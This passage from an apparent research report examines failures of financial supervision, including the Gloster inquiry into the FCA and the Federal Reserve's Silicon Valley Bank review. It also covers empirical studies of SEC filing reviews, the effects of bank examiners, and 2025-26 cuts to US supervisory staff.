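London Capital & Finance sold bonds directly to British savers and lent out the money. It entered administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2019, when more than 11,000 people had about £237 million invested with it. The Treasury directed the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had authorised the firm, to commission an independent investigation into its own conduct. With the Treasury's approval, the FCA appointed Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, to lead it. She concluded that the FCA had not supervised the firm effectively, according to the government's announcement, *Independent investigation into the FCA's regulation and supervision*.

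Of the four cases, this one has the clearest gap in technical knowledge. Gloster found that the FCA had not given the staff who reviewed the firm's documents adequate training in analysing financial information for signs of fraud. One of her nine recommendations to the FCA was to provide this training and teach staff when to call in its specialist teams. The FCA could have filled this gap without anyone from the bond industry, because an accountant can see from a balance sheet that a lender depends on a handful of borrowers.

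Staff also looked at too little of the firm. The FCA had authorised London Capital & Finance for certain activities, but issuing its own bonds was not a regulated activity. Gloster thought officials took too narrow a view of this boundary and should have considered the whole business. The FCA did have some power over the bond business, and in December 2018 it ordered the firm to withdraw misleading advertising. The firm collapsed within weeks. An official who asks only whether each activity is regulated can give correct legal answers and still miss that the firm is unsound. A good lawyer would also have asked what the FCA could do about an authorised firm that looked dishonest, so the fault was in how staff used the law as much as in how many lawyers there were.

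Bond Review's *Takeaways from the Gloster report into the collapse of London Capital* quotes Gloster as writing that it was "at the least, possible" that, without its errors, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would have prevented the firm from taking in as much money as it did. The FCA apologised for its errors and accepted all nine recommendations addressed to it.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the unresolved warnings

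Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, collapsed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When depositors learned of the losses, they withdrew $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve Board (2023), which had supervised the bank with the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision.

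When the bank collapsed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. Supervisors had criticised the way it managed the risk from rising interest rates in November 2022, and they were planning to lower its rating when it failed. They did not need inside knowledge of technology companies or bond dealing to see these problems, because any bank examiner knows that rising rates reduce the value of existing bonds.

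Barr's team found that staff had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew larger and more complex, and had not done enough to make it fix the weaknesses they did find. The first problem partly reflects a gap in supervisory experience, and the second concerns willingness to act. It takes practice to judge when a list of individual faults adds up to a danger. Statistical studies of many banks give better evidence than one bank's collapse on whether experienced examiners do this well.

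Barr attributed some of that reluctance to policy. Staff told his reviewers that in earlier years they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion. Gathering the proof that a court would want can take longer than supervisors have when a bank is losing deposits. The reviewers' account fits Stigler's argument that an agency's behaviour follows its political support, since the same staff might have pressed banks harder under different leaders.

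Critics dispute how far the evidence supports the Federal Reserve's account of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog judged the findings about a change in supervisory stance the most interesting in the review, but also the "most nebulous". Staff can notice a change in culture that no written policy records, but after a collapse they have a reason to remember one. Barr, who led the review, also had an interest in its findings because, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED, he had replaced Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes that eased the rules for all but the biggest banks. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, published by the think tank American Action Forum, credits the Federal Reserve with a frank account of its supervisors' errors, but objects that it blamed looser bank rules rather than inflation and its own interest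 rate increases.

That objection is more about what caused the collapse than about how the supervisors acted. Supervisors could see rates rising throughout 2022, whoever was to blame for the rise.

### The limits of evidence from inquiries

Investigators of a failure know which warning turned out to be true, but the staff at the time did not. By 2009 the SEC was receiving hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals a year, and a complaint that looks decisive in an inquiry may have arrived alongside many confident complaints about honest firms. ESMA's reviewers tried to set aside what they had learned since the collapse and challenged one another on it, but nobody can do this fully. FTI's consultants partly avoided the problem by using records that the SEC could have requested in 2005, but they knew before they started that the trades were false.

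The choice of investigator also matters. Kotz worked for the SEC and Barr for the Federal Reserve, while ESMA's team included officials from other national regulators, who may one day face a similar review. Gloster came from outside, but she and her team had backgrounds in law. The colleagues who appeared with her before the UK Parliament were a barrister and two lawyers from the firm Dechert. Auditors leading the same inquiry might have asked different questions.

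Agencies seldom reject the recommendations of such inquiries. The SEC's examination office agreed with all 37 of FTI's, and the FCA accepted Gloster's. This agreement is weak evidence that the investigators found the right cause, because an agency under public attack has little to gain by arguing, and promising training is easier than admitting that its staff were afraid of an important firm.

The most serious limit is that inquiries cover only failures. Suppose an agency carries out 1,000 inspections, 800 by teams of lawyers and 200 by mixed teams, and each kind of team misses something serious in one of every 100 inspections. Teams of lawyers will be responsible for eight of the ten failures. Someone who reads the ten inquiries may conclude that lawyers are the problem, although both kinds of team did equally well. If the agency sends its mixed teams to the firms that are hardest to inspect,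 those teams may miss serious problems more often even if they are better at the work.

A few inquiries can still disprove a sweeping claim. The New York team waited for an options specialist, and one of its members asked the right question about Madoff's options, but the team still missed the fraud, so market knowledge on a team is not always enough. Wirecard shows that training in accounting is not always enough either, and Silicon Valley Bank shows that staff can identify a weakness without getting a bank to correct it. To learn how often practitioners, accountants or lawyers succeed, researchers need records that also cover the errors regulators caught.

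## Accountants and lawyers compared in the SEC's filing reviews

In the SEC's filing reviews, staff write to companies with questions about their accounts, name the people who worked on each letter, and publish the correspondence. Some of the companies later correct those accounts, so researchers can see who was on each team and which errors it caught or missed.

### How a filing review works

A 2002 law requires the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance to review every listed company at least once every three years. The division has exceeded that minimum, reviewing an average of 45% of companies a year between 2006 and 2016, according to Pan's *Regulatory Oversight and Reporting Quality* (2023). Staff may read a whole filing, read only the financial statements and related discussion, or check particular issues, according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019).

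Usually an examiner reads the filing and drafts comments, and a second staff member checks that they match what the division tells other companies. The company has ten days to reply. It may explain its accounting, agree to change a future filing or amend the current one, and letters go back and forth until the staff write that they have no more comments. Do and Zhang, in *Styles of Regulators*, studied 5,604 of these exchanges about annual reports between 2005 and 2015. The median exchange covered 12 topics and took four rounds and 46 days.

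The balance between the accountants and lawyers who review filings has changed over time. Brian Lane, who ran the division until 1999, recalled that the vast majority of its staff were then attorneys and that there had since been a big shift to accountants (Maine, 2017, *AICPA conference panelists discuss SEC comment letter process*). The shift later partly reversed. Hills, Kubic and Mayew (2020), in *SEC Disclosure Regulation of State Sponsors of Terrorism and Financial Reporting Oversight*, used a freedom of information request to count the division's staff. They found that the share of accountants fell from 51% in 2005 to 44% in 2015, while the share of lawyers rose from 36% to 43%. An average review team had two accountants and slightly less than one lawyer.

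### Scoring a review by what happens later

Matthew Kubic, an accounting researcher, devised a way to score these reviews using restatements. A team gets credit for catching an error if, during the exchange or within 135 days, the company restates the accounts under review on a topic the team raised, or announces a restatement and attributes it to the SEC's comments. Any other restatement of those accounts counts as a miss.

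The detection rate is the number of errors the review team caught divided by the number that anyone found. Suppose a retailer has overstated its inventory by counting damaged goods at full price. The team caught the error if the examiner asks how the company values damaged goods and the company restates two months later. The team missed it if the examiner asks only about leases and the company's auditor finds the problem the following year. If nobody ever finds the error, the accounts count as clean, so the detection rate overstates the share of all errors that the SEC catches.

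The rate differs a lot between versions of Kubic's work. His summary of a 2017 draft, *How Effective Is the SEC in Identifying Financial Reporting Errors?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), gives 47.6%. The published version, *Examining the Examiners* (Kubic, 2021), implies about 34%.

| Version | Reviews of accounts that the company restated | Reviews that caught an error | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
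| Kubic's 2017 draft | 13.3% | 6.3% | 47.6% |
| Kubic's published paper, 2021 | 13.6% | 4.6% | 34% |
| Hills and colleagues' draft, 2020 | 11.8% | 3.2% | 26.8% |

The draft and published versions of Kubic's paper contain almost the same share of accounts with a known error, but the SEC catches more of them in the draft. This suggests that Kubic tightened the test for a catch before publication. The detection rate therefore depends heavily on a researcher's judgement about when a letter caused a correction. Comparisons between teams are safer if they use the same test throughout.

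### What an extra accountant adds

Kubic found that larger teams detect more errors, and that the number of accountants on the team accounts for the association. In the sample studied by Hills and colleagues, the average review had a 3.2% chance of catching an error. Each extra accountant was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in that chance, and each extra lawyer with a decrease of about 0.3 points, though the result for lawyers was only weakly significant. On these figures, replacing one accountant with a lawyer on an average team would cut the errors it caught by nearly two-fifths.

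It is surprising that adding a lawyer would make a team worse, since the accountants are still there. One possible explanation is that lawyers join the more complicated reviews. Hills and colleagues propose that some legal work takes time the team would otherwise spend on the accounts. Their example is the SEC's questions about business in countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. In 2012 staff asked Mattel about a news article on Barbie dolls in Iranian shops, and asked Heinz about reports of its ketchup in Cuba and Iran. The share of letters with such questions rose from 2% in 2005 to 8% in 2016, and teams with more lawyers asked them more often.

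Among accounts with a known error, a letter that raised the subject was 11.8 percentage points less likely to catch the error, against an average detection rate of 26.8%. A company that trades in many countries may be both harder to review and more likely to get the question. Hills and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing similar companies, and the result held. They also found that these letters asked fewer questions about accounting, which is easier to explain by a shortage of time than by a complicated business. Kubic's 2017 draft also suggests that time pressure matters, since teams missed more errors when an unexpected rush of share offerings and mergers added to their workload.

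Financial incentives seem to have made little difference. The draft put the SEC's reward to an examiner for finding an error at less than $1,000. The published paper reports no economically significant link between an examiner's performance and pay or career incentives. deHaan (2015) examines how performance relates to later careers for the SEC's trial lawyers.

These studies compare reviews as the SEC happened to staff them. Pan looked for staffing changes unrelated to the individual company. Every few years, the SEC moves some industries from one review office to another. After a move, companies' review teams included more accountants, and the companies were more likely to get a comment letter and less likely to restate their accounts. Restatements prompted by the SEC became more common, while those without its involvement became rarer.

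The fall in restatements fits the idea that accountants improve reviews, but the new office also brings reviewers who have not seen the company before. Companies also know in advance which office will review them, and Pan thinks they prepare better accounts because they expect closer scrutiny. The fall therefore cannot show how much the extra accountants contributed.

### Licences and law degrees

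Kubic and Pan count accountants and lawyers by occupation, while Do and Zhang look at the qualifications of the person each letter names as the contact for questions. A reviewer at the 75th percentile raised 44% more topics than one at the 25th, after adjusting for the company's industry, size and finances.

Do and Zhang then searched LinkedIn and other public pages for the 358 reviewers in their sample and found backgrounds for 250, of whom 60 reported a licence as a certified public accountant (CPA) and 65 had a law degree. Lawyers raised 39% fewer topics than otherwise similar reviewers. This figure comes from the lawyer coefficient of −0.493, which has to be converted because the statistical model uses logarithms (e^−0.493 ≈ 0.61). The next table converts the other coefficients in the same way.

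| Reviewer's qualification | Topics raised | Rounds, for the same number of topics | Days, for the same number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting licence | 9% more | 4% fewer | 9% fewer |
| Law degree | 39% fewer | 30% more | 91% more |

The last two columns make lawyers look slower than they are, because they compare letters of equal length and lawyers write shorter ones. Combining the coefficients to compare whole reviews shows that lawyers took only 3% more rounds than otherwise similar colleagues, but 31% more days. That is about two extra weeks on a review that would otherwise last 46 days.

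Lawyers also wrote about different subjects. Accounting made up 43% of the topics in the average letter, but its share was 39 percentage points lower when the reviewer had a law degree. These reviewers wrote more about matters such as executive pay, litigation and the company's discussion of its results. Most of them were probably handling the legal side of the filing, and a colleague may have checked the accounts, so this gap doesn't show that lawyers are more lenient or put in less effort.

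#### Odds of a later restatement

Do and Zhang also asked whether the company restated its accounts in the three years after the review. An accounting licence was associated with 70% lower odds of a restatement in one model and 83% lower odds in another. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a company that would otherwise have a 10% chance of restating, 70% lower odds would mean a 3.2% chance, and 83% lower odds would mean a 1.9% chance.

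Both models let the effect of a licence vary with the length of the review, which one measures in rounds and the other in days. The 70% applies to a one-round review and the 83% to a one-day review, and very few reviews are that short. For the median review, the same equations give 27% lower odds when length is measured in rounds (four) and 96% lower odds when it is measured in days (46). Licensed reviewers do better in both models, but the estimates of the benefit differ so much that neither the 70% nor the 83% should guide a hiring decision.

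Almost everyone in the sample had trained in accounting or law, and the model accounts for law degrees separately, so it mainly compares licensed reviewers with accountants who did not report a licence. Some of those accountants may have had a licence but left it off their profiles.

For lawyers, Do and Zhang found no statistically significant link with later restatements, but the data can't show whether lawyers did as well as accountants. The estimate in the first model is so imprecise that it is compatible with lawyers having anywhere from a hundredth to eighty times the odds of their colleagues.

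Kubic also differs from Do and Zhang on restatements. Kubic counts a restatement soon after the letter as a success, because the team has found an error, whereas Do and Zhang count any restatement within three years against the reviewer. If licensed accountants catch more errors, they should cause more restatements and look worse on Do and Zhang's measure, yet they look better. This may be because companies take more care after a demanding review, or because some reviewers settle problems by asking for a change in the next filing, which corrects the accounts without a formal restatement.

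### Reviewing the clients of a former employer

Many of the SEC's accountants trained at the firms that audit the companies they now review. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit most listed companies in the United States. An examiner who once worked at KPMG and now reviews a KPMG client is a connected examiner. She doesn't inspect KPMG directly, but any error she found in the client's accounts would be one that KPMG had failed to stop.

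In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva matched the work histories of more than 250 of the division's accountants to over 19,000 reviews. Among accounts with a known error, teams with a connected examiner were about 30% less likely to catch it. They were less likely to ask about the part of the accounts that was wrong, and when they did ask, their questions were less likely to lead to a restatement.

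McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, which covers the version that *The Accounting Review* accepted, reports that teams with no connected examiner caught 32% of errors, while teams with one caught 16% to 19%, depending on team size. The rate for teams with a connected examiner is 40% to 50% lower, a wider gap than the 30% in the earlier summary. Some of the wider gap could come from differences between the companies or the teams, which researchers usually adjust for, so 30% is the more cautious figure.

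Of the reviewers, 76% had worked for a Big Four firm. A former KPMG accountant is connected when she reviews a KPMG client and unconnected when she reviews a Deloitte client, so most examiners in both groups have similar careers. The result is therefore evidence that a tie to the particular audit firm weakens a review, but it provides little evidence about whether experience at audit firms in general makes people lenient.

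The effect was strongest in an examiner's first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade. It was weaker for examiners who had worked elsewhere between the audit firm and the SEC. The SEC seems to be aware of the problem in an examiner's first year, when the chance of being assigned a former employer's client was only 3%. That chance rose to 25% in the second year, when the effect was still near its strongest.

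Toynbee, in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, stresses that these examiners had no financial stake in the outcome and no continuing relationship with the audit firm. She suspects that the bias is unconscious, which would make it a case of cultural capture. But even without any loyalty to the firm, an examiner who trained at KPMG may have learned to see KPMG's usual treatment of an item as correct, and so not ask about it. This would explain the missing questions better than it explains why connected examiners' questions led to fewer corrections, since an examiner who asks about an item has already spotted the issue.

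Do and Zhang found a related pattern that doesn't depend on a past employer. When the SEC reviewer and the person answering for the company both held an accounting licence, or both lacked one, the letter raised about 8% fewer topics. Reviewers may trust people with a similar background more, as Kwak's account of cultural capture predicts. But the evidence is mixed, since these reviews also took about 11% longer for the same number of topics, which one wouldn't expect from a lenient reviewer.

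### When a conflicted expert still does better

The connected-examiner effect is an argument against hiring from audit firms only if a regulator could get better reviews from someone else. A simple calculation shows how much better. Suppose that experts catch a share p of errors when they have no connection to the auditor, and that a share c of their reviews are connected. They catch 30% fewer errors in those reviews, or 0.7p. Their average detection rate is then

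p(1 − c) + 0.7pc = p(1 − 0.3c).

A less skilled team with no connections catches a share q. The experts do better on average when q is below p(1 − 0.3c), that is, when c is below (1 − q/p) ÷ 0.3.

The baseline rates in the next table are invented. In it, unconnected experts catch 40% of errors and the less skilled team catches 25% to 38%. The last column repeats the calculation with the largest raw gap, a loss of 50%.

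| Less skilled team catches | Experts do better if connected reviews are below (30% loss) | Experts do better if connected reviews are below (50% loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 17% | 10% |
| 35% | 42% | 25% |
| 30% | 83% | 50% |
| 25% | Any share | 75% |

If the loss is 30%, a team that catches fewer than 28% of errors cannot do better than the experts, even if every expert review is connected. A team that catches nearly as many errors as the experts does better than them if a modest number of their reviews are connected.

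A realistic value for c is probably higher than 25%, the chance that a single examiner in her second year is connected. The average team has two accountants, and if each independently has a 25% chance of being connected, about 44% of reviews will include at least one connected examiner. The experts in the example would then catch about 35% of errors with a 30% loss, and 31% with a 50% loss.

The only evidence on how far a less skilled team falls short is the staffing figures in Hills and colleagues' paper. If replacing one accountant with a lawyer cuts detection by nearly two-fifths, the less skilled team catches about 61% as many errors as the experts. The experts would then do better at any value of c if the loss is 30%, and at values of c up to about 78% if the loss is 50%. This comparison is rough because it combines two studies with different samples and assumes that the staffing difference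 caused the difference in detection.

The SEC could also give a review to another expert, which would be cheaper than hiring different people. In the example, reviewers would catch about 347 of 1,000 accounts with errors if 44% of reviews were connected, and 400 if none were. Each review office had 25 to 35 professionals in the years that Do and Zhang studied, so a manager could often swap a former KPMG accountant for a former Deloitte one. Toynbee warns that limited staffing would make a strict cut-off hard to apply. But the effect fades, so the SEC would not have to keep examiners away from a former employer's clients for their whole careers.

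### What the scores leave out

All of these comparisons use errors in accounts, and a lawyer's best work may never affect them. If a lawyer makes a company disclose a lawsuit or a payment to the chief executive's brother, the accounts may need no correction, and she gets no credit. Restatements also leave out errors that the whole profession accepts, because if every large audit firm wrongly approves the same accounting treatment, no company will restate and all the accounts will count as clean.

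The letters are also an incomplete record of the reviews. The SEC completes many reviews without sending any comments, and Kubic's detection rates cover only reviews that produced a letter, so they leave out examiners who read faulty accounts and had no questions. Staff sometimes comment orally as well. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Division of Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review and Comment Letter* (2017) recommended improvements in how the division documents written and oral comments, which suggests that even its internal files were incomplete.

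Researchers have also had to rely on indirect evidence about who reviews which filings. An SEC employee told Do and Zhang that managers assign reviews by availability, not background, and most of the links they found between reviewers and types of company were weak. Licensed accountants were slightly less likely to review profitable companies and clients of the largest audit firms. But the 3% figure for first-year examiners shows that managers sometimes consider a person's background. If managers also assign their best accountants to the filings that look most suspicious, a simple count of the problems caught will overstate how good those accountants are at finding them.

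An accountant's job title or licence doesn't show whether they have worked in finance, which is closer to what people mean when they call for more industry hires. *Does the Financial Experience of SEC Regional Directors Impact SEC Investigations?* (Blann, 2023) provides some evidence on such experience from another part of the SEC, its regional offices, where most directors had none. The paper compares offices before and after they got a director with financial experience, using other offices as a benchmark, and finds that directors with that experience opened 62% more investigations. They may have recognised more misconduct or needed less evidence to open a case, and the number of investigations alone doesn't show which.

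## What bank supervision gains from experienced examiners

Regulators send more examiners to banks in trouble, so simply comparing examiner hours with bank failures would make examiners appear to cause the failures. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that US examinations more than double in frequency and length before a failure. To learn what examiners achieve, researchers need cases in which something other than a bank's condition determined who examined it. An office move in 1983 and a 1994 law on the timing of examinations created such cases.

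US bank examiners summarise their findings in a CAMELS rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The letters stand for capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A downgrade can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums, and it often comes with demands for change.

### The office that lost its supervisors

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were lenders that mostly made home mortgages. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them, and the one in Little Rock, Arkansas, covered five southern states. Texans had campaigned since the 1950s to move it to Dallas, and they succeeded once Arkansas lost influence in Congress. The office moved in September 1983, a few months after the national board approved the plan. Of its 48 supervision staff, 37 resigned, including the head of the division. Most of the other eleven were clerical staff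 or junior assistants, and only two worked in the field, dividing almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled at most three.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move as a natural experiment, an event that affects some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to the firms. A government report before the move had listed easier travel as its only main advantage. Federally chartered thrifts followed the same federal rules everywhere, so they could compare changes at thrifts inside and outside the district. Suppose risky loans rose from 10% to 17% of assets in the district, and from 8% to 10% elsewhere. The estimated effect would be five percentage points, the seven-point rise minus the two points that would probably have happened anyway.

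Two groups of staff oversaw thrifts. Examiners, who worked for the national board, checked the accounts for breaches of the rules. They could not value a thrift's loans or tell it to correct anything. Supervisory agents, who worked for the regional bank, visited thrifts, judged the quality of their loans and managers, and pressed their boards to act. The move removed nearly all the agents at once but far fewer examiners. Examinations still fell by 28%, and most lasted less than a day instead of the usual several days.

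| Measure | Thrifts in the district, relative to thrifts elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments, as a share of assets | Up 3.5 to 5 points on average, and over 7 points by the end of 1985 |
| Total assets | Grew 15–21% more |
| Reported capital, as a share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Capital without accounting devices, as a share of assets | Down about 1 point |

The thrifts looked safer on paper because they counted items such as goodwill and deferred losses as capital.

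At the start of 1986, the chairman of the national board got the other eleven districts to lend this district 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. A veteran who joined the district's staff at that time told the Senate that examinations more than tripled from 1985. Many thrifts had gone two or three years without a full examination. Enforcement actions rose by 76%, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the borrowed staff arrived.

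An oil boom and bust hit the region in the same years, so Kandrac and Schlusche compared thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, with thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which was in another district. The Arkansas thrifts still took more risk. Similar commercial banks in the district faced the same economy but had different supervisors, and they showed no extra risk-taking.

The estimate of extra failures is less secure. Kandrac and Schlusche used other districts to estimate how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure, then applied this to the extra risk in the district. They found 30% higher odds, or about five percentage points, which they convert into 24 additional failures at a cost of $5.4 billion. But only about 170 of the district's thrifts had federal charters, and five percent of 170 is eight or nine. The figure of 24 therefore seems to assume the same effect at the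 state-chartered thrifts, which the main analysis left out.

The 250 supervisors who visited in 1986 had no prior knowledge of these thrifts, so what they had learned supervising others was useful immediately. But the study cannot separate the effect of their skill from the effect of their numbers. The two years before they came are better evidence about types of staff. In those years, staff who checked accounts against the rules still visited, though less often and more briefly, and the thrifts took more risk anyway. This suggests that checking the books does little unless someone can also judge the loans and demand changes.

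Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) quotes Kandrac and Schlusche's argument that the result applies today. If even the supervisor that many thought the least effective in the country made a difference, they reason, modern ones should too. But thrifts in 1983 had very little capital and had only recently been allowed to make riskier loans, so they may have had more reason and more opportunity to misbehave than most banks have now.

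### Federal and state examiners who take turns

State-chartered banks in the United States have both a state regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). To spare these banks two examinations a year, the Riegle Act of 1994 and later rules had state and federal examiners take turns, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. State-chartered banks made up about 80% of commercial banks but held only 38% of the assets, because many of the largest banks have national charters.

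*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) used the rotation between state and federal examiners to compare how they rate the same bank. A bank's loans are as likely to go bad in a year when state examiners visit as in a year when federal examiners do, so the banks' health can't explain a difference in downgrades across thousands of banks and many cycles. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading more often. The gap was widest on the rating for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement.

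Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits. Some began to tidy their accounts as a federal examination approached, so the true difference in strictness is probably larger than the difference in ratings.

A tougher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues found that states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures, and that a wider gap between state and federal ratings at an individual bank predicted later distress there. The comparison between states is weaker evidence than the rotation, since a poor local economy could both make examiners lenient and cause banks to fail. State examiners were most lenient where unemployment was high.

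Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to concern for the local economy and to shortages of money and skilled staff at state agencies. They found no support for explanations based on corruption, in which they included the revolving door. Kandrac and Schlusche note that the number of examiners did not explain leniency in that study, so the staffing problem was probably not just too few examiners.

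### How well examiners foresee failures

Correia and colleagues used confidential records of every US commercial bank examination from 2000 to 2023. Examiners' CAMELS ratings strongly predicted which banks would fail within a year. Examiners also made banks admit to losses. Banks often revised their published accounts just after an examination, and these revisions made up as much as half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years. More than 80% of the banks that failed had faced a public enforcement action, compared with 35% of the others.

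Tomy, of the University of Chicago's business school, objects that predicting failure a year ahead is an easy test. Simple accounting ratios have done it since the 1960s, and one well-known formula is 95% accurate a year out. An examiner might also give a 5 only when anyone could see that the bank was finished, perhaps to protect her own reputation. Supervisors also usually decide when a failing bank closes, so a rating of 5 followed by closure is partly an announcement of what the regulator is about to do.

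The study's evidence on strictness is stronger because it uses the rotation. When the 2008 crisis began, some banks happened to be due for a federal examiner and others for a state one. Overstretched supervisors then concentrated on banks they had already marked as troubled, so an early strict examination led to years of closer attention. Banks that drew the strict examiner recognised more losses and paid less in dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4% failed overall, and their failures came about a year sooner.

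The insurance fund lost around 9% less on these failures, relative to the banks' assets. Correia and colleagues compare this with an average loss of 23% of assets, so they probably mean nine cents less per dollar of assets. They suggest several reasons, including that strict supervisors close somewhat healthier banks.

Strict supervision can reduce the loss per bank failure and still increase the fund's total loss. Suppose that, of 1,000 banks of equal size, 20 fail under lenient supervision at a loss of 23% of assets, and 52 fail under strict supervision at a loss of 14%. The fund loses 4.6 banks' worth of assets under lenient supervision and 7.3 under strict supervision. Strictness saves the fund money only if enough of the 32 extra banks would have failed later anyway, at a higher cost. Strict supervision also reduced lending during the crisis, including types of loan that rarely defaulted.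 Tomy points out that the study therefore can't determine how strict examiners should be.

### What examiners know beyond public data

*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) studies whether examiners add anything to what an outsider could work out. It covers 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, between 2005 and 2023. A statistical model that used earlier ratings, published accounts and market data explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. The remaining variation could come from private information, the examiner's judgement or chance.

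Beyhaghi and colleagues looked at when examiners departed furthest from the grades a model predicted. On-site examinations differed from the predictions by 0.027 of a grade more than off-site ones, mainly because of banks whose shares are not publicly traded. Examiners based more than 50 miles away stayed 0.033 of a grade closer to the model. These differences equal 12% and 15% of the average departure, which was about 0.22 of a grade. The effect of distance held when a bank got a new examiner, which makes it less likely that regulators were simply sending nearby staff to unusual banks.

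A rating one grade tougher than the model predicted led banks to shrink their assets by 5.9% and raise their capital ratios by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Ratings differed from the model's predictions by less than a quarter of a grade on average, so the usual effect is much smaller. Examiners who were tough on one bank tended to be tough on others. Ratings were most lenient relative to the model during the 2008 crisis, toughest in 2014, and lenient again before the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and other banks.

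Tomy's main criticism is of the method. Write a rating as

R = a + bX + cZ + u,

where X is public data, Z is what the examiner learns privately, and u is chance. The model leaves out Z. If Z tends to move with X, as when bad managers make bad loans, the model credits some of the examiner's private knowledge to the public data. What remains is then

c(Z − kX) + u,

where k measures how closely Z follows X. This remainder leaves out part of what examiners know and includes random error, so the unexplained 20–30% could either understate or overstate their contribution. Tomy recommends putting the public data and the measures of access, such as distance, into a single equation. The finding that visits matter more at banks with little public information is easier to trust than the percentage, because it is what one would expect if examiners were learning something there.

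### Experience as an examiner and experience as a banker

None of these studies compares examiners who have worked at banks with examiners who haven't. Kandrac and Schlusche measure what happens when most supervisors disappear, Agarwal and colleagues compare examiners by employer, Correia and colleagues by strictness, and Beyhaghi and colleagues by how close they get to the bank. The results support having examiners present and letting them use their judgement, but they don't show that a former loan officer would do the job better than an accountant or lawyer with the same years of supervisory experience.

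The evidence on length of experience is also indirect. In 1984, trainees made up about twice as large a share of examiners in the Little Rock district as nationally, but the district was also short of staff.

The president of the Little Rock office had warned before the move that skills such as supervision were "not routinely available in any job market". Dallas was the region's financial centre and had plenty of bankers, yet the district still needed outside help more than two years later. This is weak evidence that banking experience alone does not prepare someone to be a supervisor, because a federal order to cut staff at the end of 1983 also discouraged recruitment. A banker who had been through the same training might have done well.

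The rotation studies give reason to doubt that an examiner's background determines how they behave. State and federal examiners rate the same banks on the same scale, yet their ratings differ depending on which agency they work for.

### Staff cuts in 2025 and 2026

US bank supervisors have since lost many of their staff. The table includes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

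| Agency | What the figure counts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC | All staff | Over 6,300, start of 2025 | Just over 5,000, January 2026 | −20% |
| FDIC | Posts for examiners of financial risk | 1,733 in 2025 budget | 1,506 in 2026 budget | −13% |
| FDIC | Posts for examiners of consumer compliance | 479 in 2025 budget | 378 in 2026 budget | −21% |
| OCC | All staff, full-time equivalent | 3,618 in 2024 | 2,767 estimated for 2026 | −24% |
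| Federal Reserve Board | Posts in the supervision and regulation division | Nearly 500 | About 350 by end of 2026 | −30% |

The FDIC's examiner figures come from Gentry (2025), *Proposed 2026 FDIC Operating Budget*. Gentry, the agency's chief financial officer, wrote that the FDIC could still carry out every examination the law requires and that it has fewer banks to supervise. The OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* puts supervision staff at 3,090 in 2025 and 2,455 in 2026. The OCC's other activities are cut by almost exactly the same proportion, so the agency probably spread the total cut evenly across activities and did not count the examiners who were leaving.

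The planned Federal Reserve reduction reported in Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) applies to the Washington division that sets policy. Staff at the regional Reserve Banks carry out the examinations, and will continue to do so under a reorganisation into five regions, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*.

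These cuts are much smaller than the loss in Little Rock, where more than three-quarters of the supervision staff left at once. Nobody knows whether losing one risk examiner in eight has a proportionate effect or little effect until losses reach some threshold. Which staff leave may matter more than how many. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026) reports that new examiners take three years to train and that another 797 staff could retire in 2026. Early-retirement offers tend to attract long-serving staff, as buyouts did at the SEC.

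Regulators are also reducing examiners' workload. As many as 188 more community banks may qualify for examinations every 18 months instead of every 12 (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*). But Beyhaghi and colleagues' results suggest that visits are most valuable at banks whose shares don't trade, including many small banks. New OCC and FDIC standards also direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). That could make up for some of the lost staff if, as Federal Reserve vice chair for supervision Michelle Bowman argues, examiners had been spending their time on paperwork.

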